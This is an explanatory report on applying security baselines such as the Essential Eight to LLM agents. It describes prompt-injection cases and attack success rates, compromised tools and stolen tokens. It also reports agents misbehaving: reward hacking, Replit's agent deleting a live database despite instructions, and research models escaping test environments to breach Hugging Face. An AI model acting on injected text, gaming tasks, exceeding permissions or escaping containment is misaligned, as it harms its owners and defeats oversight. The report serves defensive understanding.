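# Security baselines for LLM agents: credentials, application control and limits on actions

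## What are security baselines, and what is an LLM agent?

A security baseline is a minimum set of controls that an organisation should have, whatever the particulars of its systems. A control is a single safeguard, technical or procedural, such as a rule that staff install critical patches within 48 hours or that administrators keep a separate account for administrative work. Governments and standards bodies publish baselines so that organisations do not have to work out for themselves which safeguards matter most, and so that an auditor or regulator can hold them all to the same list.

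These lists were written with people and conventional software in mind. An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. An agent can send an email, run a program or change a record itself, whereas a chatbot returns text for a person to use.

### Baselines, catalogues and overlays

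A baseline is usually a set of controls selected from a control catalogue, which lists safeguards for many kinds of system and levels of sensitivity. No organisation applies a whole catalogue, so each picks the controls that suit a given system, starting from the baseline as a minimum.

In Australia the catalogue is the *Information security manual* (ISM) from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. An organisation that follows the ISM defines its system, selects and adapts controls, implements and assesses them, has a senior officer accept the remaining risk, and monitors the result. Markings on each control show which systems it suits, from non-classified to TOP SECRET. An organisation must comply with the ISM only where legislation or a lawful direction requires it. ASD also calls the ISM's guidelines a baseline, in a looser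 sense, and warns that they are not exhaustive for any type of system or technology.

The Essential Eight is a much shorter list. It contains eight mitigation strategies that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) recommends as a minimum. ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model and ISM mapping* (2019) ties every requirement to a numbered ISM control. The lowest tier has 48 requirements but maps to 46 separate controls, because two controls each apply to both patching strategies.

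The American counterpart of the ISM is Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its fifth revision, published in 2020, sorts the controls into twenty families, such as access control and incident response. A companion volume, SP 800-53B, uses the catalogue to define three security baselines, for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. ASD instead grades the Essential Eight by the attacker's skill and persistence.

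When a general baseline fits a system badly, an organisation can use an overlay, a published set of changes that adapts the baseline to one kind of system. An overlay may add or remove controls, change their settings, or explain how to interpret them in an unfamiliar environment. For example, a general baseline requires screens to lock after a period of inactivity. This is sensible in an office but can be dangerous in a plant control room, where an operator may have to respond to an emergency at once. NIST's overlay for industrial control systems allows for this difference and keeps the rest of the baseline.

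### The Essential Eight and its maturity levels

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) built the Essential Eight to protect internet-connected IT networks, and it cautions that other measures may suit industrial equipment or mobile devices better. Its *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017) sets out what each strategy requires. ASD released a successor framework, *ASD Essentials*, in October 2026 and is maintaining both during a transition. The table gives examples of the requirements at the lowest tier, Maturity Level One.

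| Strategy | Examples from Maturity Level One |
|---|---|
| Patch applications | Fix flaws in online services within 48 hours of a patch's release if the vendor rates them critical or a working exploit exists |
| Patch operating systems | Patch workstations within a month; replace systems that the vendor no longer supports |
| Multi-factor authentication | Ask users for two forms of proof, such as a password and a device, before they reach online services that hold sensitive data |
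| Restrict administrative privileges | Give administrators a separate account for privileged work and, with stated exceptions, keep that account off the internet and email |
| Application control | Let workstations run only software that the organisation has approved |
| Restrict Microsoft Office macros | Disable macros (small programs inside documents) for users with no business need; block macros in files from the internet |
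| User application hardening | Stop web browsers from processing Java and advertisements from the internet |
| Regular backups | Test that backups restore properly; stop ordinary accounts from altering or deleting them |

An organisation's maturity level runs from Zero to Three. ASD defines the levels by attackers' tradecraft (their tools and methods) and targeting (how selective they are and how much effort they put into one victim). It advises organisations to decide which tradecraft they want to withstand rather than worry about which group might use it, because a capable group may use crude methods on one target and advanced ones on another.

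At Level Zero, weaknesses remain that even an attacker with commonplace tools could exploit. Level One is meant to stop such attackers, who will take any victim and rely on freely available means, such as a public exploit for an unpatched online service or a password that was stolen elsewhere, reused or guessed. Level Two attackers choose their targets more carefully and invest more in each attack, mostly in convincing phishing messages and ways around weak multi-factor authentication. Level Three attackers depend far less on public tools, work around the target's particular defences, and may steal the token that shows a user has already logged in. The Australian Signals Directorate concedes that even Level Three will not stop someone prepared to spend enough time, money and effort.

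The requirements follow from these portraits. Level One accepts ordinary two-factor logins, but Level Two requires phishing-resistant ones, which a fake login page cannot capture and replay, because Level Two attackers phish for credentials. When attackers' habits change, ASD rewrites the level, and an organisation that has changed nothing can drop to a lower one. Chris Horlyck, head of cyber security resilience at ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre, confirmed this effect in iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*. The figures in IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift* fit his account. In 2023, 25 per cent of Australian government entities had reached Level Two across all eight strategies. ASD tightened the level that November, and the share fell to 15 per cent in 2024 before recovering to 22 per cent in 2024–25. Level Two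 has been compulsory for non-corporate Commonwealth entities, broadly federal departments and agencies, since July 2022, so a baseline can be mandatory even when most organisations fall well short of it.

ASD wants organisations to reach the same level in all eight strategies before they aim higher, but it permits exceptions if the organisation documents and approves them, keeps them few and reviews them regularly. An organisation with appropriate exceptions can still hold its rating, so a Level Two organisation may run some systems that do not meet every Level Two requirement.

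The level descriptions all concern a malicious actor trying to get into a system, or to get further once inside. Several of the eight strategies would also limit damage from other causes. For example, an account without administrative rights can destroy less, and a backup restores lost records no matter who deleted them. But none of the levels describes an authorised system that does the wrong thing with access its owner gave it.

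### One agent task, step by step

The model is only one part of an agent. The other parts include external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Ordinary software connects the parts. It sends text to the model, receives text back, and carries out the actions specified in that text.

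Suppose a finance officer wants an agent to compare a cleaning contractor's latest invoice with the purchase order and, if the amounts match, enter the invoice for payment.

Before the officer types anything, the organisation's systems have to recognise the agent as a principal, which is a person, program or agent that a system can identify and give permissions to. (Some agents have no identity of their own and act under the user's.) Administrators then have to decide what the agent may do. Under least privilege, they give it only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Here the agent would be able to read the invoices mailbox and the purchase orders and create payment entries, but not read other people's mail or change a supplier's bank details. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the opposite case, a calendar assistant that can access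 everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

The officer logs in with a password and a code from a phone. Both are credentials, a term for anything that proves an identity to a system, including keys, certificates and tokens. Multi-factor authentication protects this login. The officer then types the request, and the surrounding software combines it with the organisation's standing instructions and a description of each available tool, then sends everything to the model as text.

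The model returns a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives the details it needs. For example, the call might request a search of the invoices mailbox for messages from this contractor. So far the model has only produced text, and the software has not searched the mailbox. The software first checks the tool against an allow list of what the organisation permits, and refuses anything that is not on it. Mailbox search is on the list.

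To make the tool call that searches the mailbox, the agent's software attaches an access token to its request. An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, that grants stated permissions to whoever presents it. The mail server checks that the token is valid and that it covers this mailbox. It does not check what led the model to request the search, or whether the officer would have wanted it.

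The server returns the contractor's email with the invoice attached, and the software adds both to the model's next input. That input now contains text written by someone outside the organisation as well as the officer's request. If the email includes an instruction for payment systems to use a new account number, the model may act on it. This is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in what a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email that induces a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. The sender does not need to steal a password because the agent already has access.

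If the email is harmless, the model has the invoice but still has to find the total. It writes a few lines of code to extract the figures and compare them with the purchase order, then issues a tool call to run the code. Running it means starting a program on the organisation's computer, which application control can allow or block. But that program is probably a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which the organisation may have approved long ago, while the model has only just written the code that the interpreter will run.

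The amounts agree, so the model's next tool call creates the payment entry. The software attaches a token for the accounting system, which accepts the call. Because this call changes an outside system, the officer can no longer leave the books as they were by closing the window. Someone would have to find the entry and reverse it.

The accounting system returns a confirmation, which goes back to the model like every earlier result. The model then writes the officer a short message that contains no tool call, and the loop stops. Longer tasks repeat the loop many more times. Some agents also create sub-agents to handle parts of the work, and an event such as an incoming email can start the loop with no user present.

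### People choose, programs obey

Much of the Essential Eight applies to this task unchanged. The server that runs the agent needs patches, and the accounting records need backups. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue that organisations should secure agents within their existing frameworks, because AI systems run on the same hardware and networks as everything else. In the same guidance, they accept that governance designed for people does not always carry over to autonomous agents. Horlyck went a little further in June 2026, telling iTnews that agents might warrant their own chapter because prompt injection, and the identity and access needs of non-human entities on a network, differed enough from conventional controls.

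The requirements are difficult to apply to agents because they assume that the user is a person. At Level One, an organisation validates a request for privileged access when somebody first makes it. At Level Two, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's mapping, the access lapses after 45 days of inactivity, or after twelve months unless someone revalidates it. Those intervals suit employees, who change jobs occasionally and can be asked what they were doing, but an agent may make dozens of decisions in an afternoon under one approval.

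Level Two does cover service accounts, which are accounts that software uses, and requires their credentials to be long, unique and unpredictable. This protects the accounts from thieves but does not control what software does with credentials it legitimately holds. That was less of a concern with conventional software, because a programmer had fixed in advance which actions it could take and when. Under application control, an organisation similarly examines a program, approves it and expects it to keep behaving the same way.

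In the invoice task, the model, rather than the officer or a programmer, chose to write a script and what to put in it. On another day it might respond to the same request with a different series of actions, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes of agents in general. Baselines are designed for people who choose actions and programs that behave as written, but an LLM agent is a program that chooses its own actions.

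## How do agents come to misuse the access they are given?

An agent's access can be misused in four ways. Someone can plant hostile text where the agent will read it. One of the agent's components, such as a tool or a software package, can be malicious. A thief can use the agent's credentials. The model can also do something its task did not call for, without anyone interfering. Together these routes form a threat model, a description of what could cause harm, what it would control and how far it could reach.

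The nearest thing to an official American list is in the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST. It names three kinds of risk that come from having a machine-learning model in a system. The first is adversarial attack, either while the model is in use, as with prompt injection, or during training, through data poisoning. The second is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately planted in the model. The third is a model that nobody has tampered with but whose behaviour still threatens the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example because it pursues the wrong objective.

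CAISI sets aside the risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in login mechanisms. That makes sense for a research agenda, but an organisation that runs agents has to include stolen credentials in its threat model, because a thief who holds an agent's token can do whatever the token permits. The organisation can group backdoored models with compromised tools and packages, since it usually gets all of them from outside suppliers.

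| Route | What the attacker or model controls | What it can reach | Baseline control in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text | Part of what the agent reads, such as an email or web page | Anything the agent's permissions allow | Least privilege; none of the Essential Eight checks the text itself |
| Compromised tool, package or model | A component that the organisation has installed or connected | Data that passes through the component, the agent's permissions and sometimes the whole computer | Application control |
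| Stolen credentials | A key or token that belongs to the agent | Every service that accepts it | Multi-factor authentication at login; strong, unique credentials for service accounts |
| Model that exceeds its task | The agent's choice of actions | The agent's permissions, plus any weakness the model finds | Restricted privileges; backups limit the damage |

### Hostile text in what the agent reads

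CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes prompt injection as an example of a long-standing security problem, in which a system fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. In the invoice task, anyone who could email the finance mailbox could have planted an instruction.

An agent that follows planted text becomes a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone manipulates into using its permissions for them. The attacker may also be an insider. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company devices. An employee outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, which the employee could not have done directly.

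An outsider may be able to make an agent misuse its access just by sending an email. In 2025, security researchers found a flaw of this kind, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. An attacker could have sent the user an email that caused Copilot to pass internal data out of the organisation. The user did not have to click on anything (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Tighter logins would not have helped, because Copilot had permission to read all the data involved. It lacked a reliable barrier between a stranger's text and the organisation's own information. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and said it knew of no customers who had been affected.

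Attackers also plant instructions on ordinary websites. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.1 million pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026 and that automatic filters had flagged as possible attacks. Three language models voted on each page, and in about 58,000 cases, or 5 per cent, a majority found an instruction that tried to redirect an agent. This shows that such instructions exist outside laboratories, but not how common they are on the web as a whole, because the sample included only pages that already looked suspicious.

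A victim may not notice a successful attack, because most users read only the agent's final reply and the attacker can try to control that too. In one test scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing message in the inbox contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If this works, the user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

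### How often prompt injection succeeds

The measured success rate of attacks depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, demonstrated this in January 2025 by testing agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging app Slack. While working on a legitimate task, the agent comes across text meant to make it carry out a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

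The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the best succeeded 81 per cent of the time on workspace tasks that had not been used to develop the attacks. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

Repeating an attack also made it more likely to succeed, because a model can respond differently to the same input. CAISI took five malicious tasks and tried each attack 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent. The tasks differed greatly in potential harm. One sent a harmless email to a stranger, while another downloaded and ran a malicious script, which could enable many further attacks. The script attack often succeeded, which is a serious weakness that the average doesn't show.

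Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply.

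Competitors could read the conversation that led up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers seldom have. But a success rate per attempt understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. Competitors found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that resistance did not rise uniformly with general ability, so a buyer cannot assume that a more capable model is safer.

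The single-attempt rate is also a poor guide to long-run risk. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, the rate for a hundred attempts would be more than 99 per cent. The lower figure suggests that the model is easier to attack in some situations than in others. An organisation would need to know which kind of situation its own agent faces.

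By mid-2026 the best models had improved again on tests with few attempts. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes attack success rates against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2 per cent for one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15. Anthropic also reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, though this result applies to Anthropic's own software. Gray Swan has since begun publishing independent comparisons. Attack success rates within 15 attempts ranged from 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

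More persistent attackers still get through. Chen and colleagues gave an automated attacker up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks. The attacker started with an instruction from a real web page and rewrote it after each failure, using the agent's response as feedback. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind used sixteen AI agents that shared notes and built on each other's best attempts. Together, the agents could make 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios.

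| Source | Target model | Attempts allowed | Attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
| Schneier | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 20.0% |
| iAfrica | Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 2.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 64 | 30.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 64 | 65.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Kimi K2 | 64 | 95.4% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 13% |
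| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 34% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 320 | 90% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 320 | 99% each |

This table lists Gemini 4 Argon at both 2.3 and 34 per cent. The difference comes partly from the number of attempts and partly from the attacker's skill. The attacking agents behind the 34 per cent figure also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When Kurakin and colleagues used the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, Argon withstood all 100 scenarios for 150 attempts. As models improve, attackers will be able to use them too.

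Kurakin and colleagues gave the attacker harmless goals, such as making an agent that is booking a tutoring session record somebody's blood pressure, so that a model could not pass merely by recognising that an action was dangerous. They also switched off the defences that Google places around its models. Their figures therefore measure how well a model ignores instructions from the wrong source, and probably overstate how often an attacker could make a deployed product do something plainly harmful. In a smaller test on AgentDojo, with the surrounding defences left on, a different attacking model and 25 attempts allowed, the attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios.

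Chen and colleagues separated attacks that only change an agent's answer from those that change something in an application, such as a file or a message. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the attacker succeeded in 40.6 per cent of the answer-only cases and 7.9 per cent of the application cases. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.4 and 28.5 per cent. The application figures are more relevant to an agent with write access, although a false answer can also do harm if a person acts on it.

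Replaying a known attack reveals little about how agents come to misuse their access. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the original instructions from web pages succeeded on at most 4 per cent of tasks before the attacker began to revise them. The scoring method also adds some uncertainty. *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark, reported an average success rate of 19.6 per cent when a language model judged the runs and 15.4 per cent under a rule-based check.

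No tested model resisted every kind of attack, and the gap between the best and worst was very wide. Choosing a resistant model can greatly reduce the risk, but an organisation still has to set the agent's permissions assuming that some hostile text will get through.

### Compromised tools, packages and models

An agent relies on components that its owner did not write, including connectors to other services, software packages and usually the model itself. An attacker who controls one of these may be able to misuse the agent's access without manipulating the model's input. Malicious code in a package, for example, runs with whatever rights the surrounding software has.

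A malicious tool can also send text to the model, which gives the tool's owner a second opportunity for prompt injection. The owner can exploit the tool's description too, because the model reads descriptions to decide which tool to call. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

Their guidance gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. The organisation reviews these permissions only once, when it launches the agent. An attacker later compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's access, including the ability to change contracts and approve payments. The attacker's actions appear in the logs as those of a trusted agent, so staff are slow to notice the attack.

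In another of the guidance's examples, a customer support agent checks its permissions at start-up and keeps relying on the result. An attacker who takes over its scheduling component can therefore use the old approval to reach sensitive account functions. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. In both examples, the organisation treated a low-risk component as harmless without considering what the agent it served could access.

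A real attack of this kind reached software developers in August 2025 through Nx, a widely used tool for building JavaScript programs that is distributed through npm, a public registry of software packages. Attackers obtained a token that let them publish new versions of Nx, and released several that stole credentials from the computers that installed them. Where the malicious code found an AI coding assistant, it instructed the assistant to search the computer for valuable files. The assistant already had access to the developer's files, so the attackers could use it without breaking into it. They then posted the stolen material in public online repositories.

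Application control was poorly suited to stopping this, because developers had chosen to install Nx and the script ran in an interpreter they needed for their work. The publisher's failure was more important, because a single stolen token was enough to release software in its name. The registry removed the malicious versions, and the Nx team revoked its tokens and adopted a publishing method that does not depend on a long-lived token. Developers who had installed the package still had to replace every credential the code might have copied.

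Models bring a similar risk. In May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer exposed a malicious imitation of a small OpenAI privacy model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. The fake model came with a script that, when run on a Windows computer, downloaded a program that steals information. Strict application control could have blocked that program, since no organisation would have approved it.

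In both incidents, the harm came from conventional malicious code. The kind of backdoor CAISI describes would instead sit in the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Application control can confirm that an organisation approved the weights file, but not that the model will behave well in every situation. Reviewers also cannot read weights as they would read a program.

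### Stolen agent credentials

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that attackers can steal an agent's keys and tokens when organisations leave them unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. An attacker can then use a service without going through the agent, so neither the model's resistance to prompt injection nor its owner's instructions can prevent the misuse.

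The use of stolen agent credentials can also be hard to detect. Monitoring systems flag activity that differs from a learned baseline, and an agent may normally read thousands of records or work through the night. A thief who stays within that pattern may not trigger an alert.

In August 2025, an intruder used this route to reach hundreds of organisations. Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on business websites. Many businesses had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, which store customer and sales records, and Drift held a token for each connection. The intruder stole these tokens from Salesloft, used them to export records from the businesses' Salesforce accounts, and then searched the records for passwords and keys to other systems.

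Multi-factor authentication did not protect the customers, because each token stood for a login that had already taken place. Long, unpredictable credentials did not help either, because the intruder copied the tokens instead of guessing them. Customers could have been exposed even if their own baseline controls were in perfect order. Narrower permissions for each token and a limit on where it could be used would have reduced the harm. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens, which cut off both Drift and the intruder, but they could not recover the exported data. Customers had to search their own records for exposed credentials and replace them.

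Attackers can use hostile text to steal credentials. One of the malicious tasks in CAISI's 2025 tests was to send a two-factor authentication code to a stranger. In a later evaluation, CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to trick into sending out users' login details than leading American models were. An agent that can read its own keys, or its user's, may therefore give an attacker access that lasts long after the conversation ends.

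### A model that exceeds its task

The model can also misuse access without an attacker. It may misread an ambiguous request, or it may satisfy the literal goal in a way that defeats its purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require restarts. Every action could fall within the agent's permissions, and measured uptime would be high.

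Gray Swan's tracker measures a closely related fault, reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes to score well without completing its task. iAfrica reports that across 25 scenarios the rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Test scenarios may prompt this behaviour more often than everyday work does, but the range shows that the choice of model matters here too.

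In July 2025, a coding agent from the startup Replit deleted a company's live database. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, cites the incident among the harms that agents have already caused. The user, a software investor named Jason Lemkin, had told the agent not to make any changes without permission. But the agent could still write to the database, so only an instruction that the model might not follow protected the data. Restricted privileges would have prevented the deletion. Lemkin recovered the data, and Replit apologised and began to separate the databases that agents use for development from live ones.

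A far larger incident began in OpenAI's research systems in July 2026. The company was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with their usual safeguards reduced, in environments designed to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. The models communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited flaws in shared infrastructure to reach the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems.

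Nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching its datasets for answers to the test they were taking. METR, a research organisation that investigated at OpenAI's request, later concluded that they seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent had not been trying to break things and had explored what it could do with some caution. By any of these accounts, the models used another company's systems to try to do well in a test.

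Both containment and monitoring failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, and did not act on others. The behaviour had first appeared more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the outside investigators, METR and its partner Redwood Research, to the events of 7 to 13 July, so they can say less about the earlier period.

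Hugging Face had already reacted by the time OpenAI understood what its models had done. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have its credentials revoked and learned that they had already stopped working. An organisation can cut off an agent by revoking its credentials, whatever the agent's motives and without knowing who is behind the activity.

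OpenAI has since promised tighter network and access controls for its research systems, stronger confinement, regular automated security tests and closer monitoring, including of the models' written reasoning. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also says that the guardrails on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. This is the company's own assessment, and those guardrails were not in use at the time. If it is right, an agent in an ordinary product would have been less likely to get as far. But companies also run agents internally, where they may relax the same safeguards to complete a test or project.

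## What do governments, standards bodies and vendors recommend?

The main documents on agent security make similar recommendations. They advise organisations to give each agent its own identity and few permissions, and to have a person approve its riskiest actions. The documents differ in who has to follow them, but almost all of this advice is voluntary. The Essential Eight, whose second level is compulsory for Australian federal departments, includes none of the controls written for agents.

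The longest document is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and five partner agencies published on 1 May 2026. ASD has also added agent controls to its catalogue, the ISM. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* sets design criteria for Australian government agencies. In the United States, NIST is preparing overlays for its SP 800-53 catalogue. ETSI, a European standards body, has published baseline requirements for AI systems in general. OWASP, a non-profit group, has published a list of the top ten risks for agents.

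| Document | Issuer and date | Audience | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Six agencies from five countries, May 2026 | Developers, vendors and operators of agents | Advice |
| ISM | ASD; agent controls added September 2026 | Security chiefs and IT managers | Binding where legislation or a lawful direction requires it |
| Essential Eight | ASD, 2017; last major revision November 2023 | Organisations with internet-connected IT | Level Two is compulsory for non-corporate Commonwealth entities |
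| ASD Essentials | ASD, October 2026 | Organisations that now use the Essential Eight | No settled date for becoming compulsory |
| *Agentic AI addendum* | Digital Transformation Agency | Australian government agencies | Criteria that agencies "should" meet |
| SP 800-53 overlays (COSIS) | NIST, since 2025 | Organisations that use SP 800-53 | In development |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI, December 2025 | Developers and operators of AI systems | Voluntary standard |
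| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP, December 2025 | Developers and security teams | Industry advice |

### The joint guidance of May 2026

The six agencies behind *Careful adoption* are ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Their most restrictive advice, in the introduction, is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give an agent broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since removing a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

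They do not define a low-risk task, so each organisation has to classify an agent's actions by their likely impact and by how easily someone could reverse them. In the earlier invoice task, reading the contractor's email and comparing two amounts would probably count as low-risk, but creating a payment entry might not. An organisation could keep the agent for the comparison and leave the entry to the finance officer. This would lose some convenience but remove the agent's ability to start a payment.

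The limit to low-risk tasks is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidance. The agencies observe that agents already support critical infrastructure and defence, and they give detailed advice on privileged requests and high-stakes approvals. An organisation that kept to low-risk tasks would need little of that advice. The limit seems to be a starting point, because in their conclusion the agencies link their caution to immature security practices, tests and standards. They want organisations to begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks, add access and autonomy in stages, and roll both back if the agent fails.

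The agencies sort the risks into five groups:

- **Privilege risks** arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when someone steals or imitates its identity.
- **Design and configuration risks** come from poor choices at set-up, such as checking permissions only once or failing to separate one agent's environment from another's.
- **Behaviour risks** cover an agent that games its goal, misreads a request, deceives its operators or follows an attacker's instructions.
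- **Structural risks** come from the connections among agents, tools and data, through which one failure can spread.
- **Accountability risks** arise when nobody can work out which agent or decision caused an outcome.

The structural and accountability groups add most to the threat model above, because they concern how far damage spreads and whether anyone can trace it. In the agencies' structural example, a small flaw causes a group of agents to keep replanning and passing unclear tasks to one another until they strain the system. Some agents then make up results, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, which feeds harmful instructions back to the group and exposes sensitive data. Fixing any single component might not have prevented this.

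In the accountability example, several agents approve a payment together. Each handles one part of the decision, and the logs are scattered among them. When the payment turns out to be wrong, the organisation cannot easily tell which agent made the error or who should answer for it. Better logs help, but the agencies concede that long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context make logs bulky, repetitive and hard to search.

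The agencies want developers to build each agent as a separate principal with its own keys or certificates. They want operators to keep a registry of agents and refuse access to any agent or key not listed in it. Operators should also replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends, and require fresh proof of identity before every privileged request.

The agencies recommend that organisations restrict agents to an allow list of approved tools and versions, and regularly verify that those tools are secure. This is similar to application control, but the advice on programs mentions neither application control nor the Essential Eight, even though ASD promotes both. The agencies also ask for attestation, in which an agent proves cryptographically that it is running the expected, unmodified code.

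Neither measure replaces application control, which restricts the programs the operating system will start. A tool allow list restricts only what the model may request, so if an approved tool runs commands, the agent could use it to start any program the computer allows. Attestation confirms that nobody has altered the agent's software, but an agent with unaltered software can still follow a stranger's instructions.

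The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval before an agent takes any action where a mistake would be serious, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, since an agent that could decide for itself might skip the check. A central component outside the model, called a policy decision point, should also verify the agent's identity and authority for each request.

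The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Agreement among agents may provide less assurance than it appears to, because text that fools the first agent could also fool reviewers that read it. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks that succeeded against the most resistant model often worked on the others.

Appendix A lists what an organisation should have in place before it adopts agents. The design items include strong authentication, least privilege, short-lived credentials, encryption, rate limits and a sandboxed environment. The development items include threat modelling, supply chain checks and a tested incident response plan. Most items on both lists would suit any modern software project, which fits the agencies' view that AI security belongs within ordinary cyber security.

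Unlike the Essential Eight, the appendix does not mention patching, backups or application control, so an organisation could meet every prerequisite and still be unable to restore a database that its agent had deleted. Elsewhere the agencies recommend ways to roll an agent back to known-good behaviour, but these would not restore lost records.

Organisations would also find it very hard to meet the prerequisite that they include only components that the owner "fully understands" and whose risks the owner accepts. No one fully understands a large language model, and the agencies themselves describe agents' decisions as opaque. A workable version would require the owner to understand what each component can access and change, which is possible without knowing how the model reaches its decisions.

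*Careful adoption* contains more than a hundred recommendations but does not number them, rank them or assign them maturity levels. Some are routine, such as logging tool use. Others depend on immature techniques, such as analysing a model's inner workings with interpretability tools to observe the reasoning behind its decisions. The paper is a thorough checklist for designers, but an auditor could not use it to determine whether an organisation had met a minimum standard.

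### Agent controls in the Information security manual

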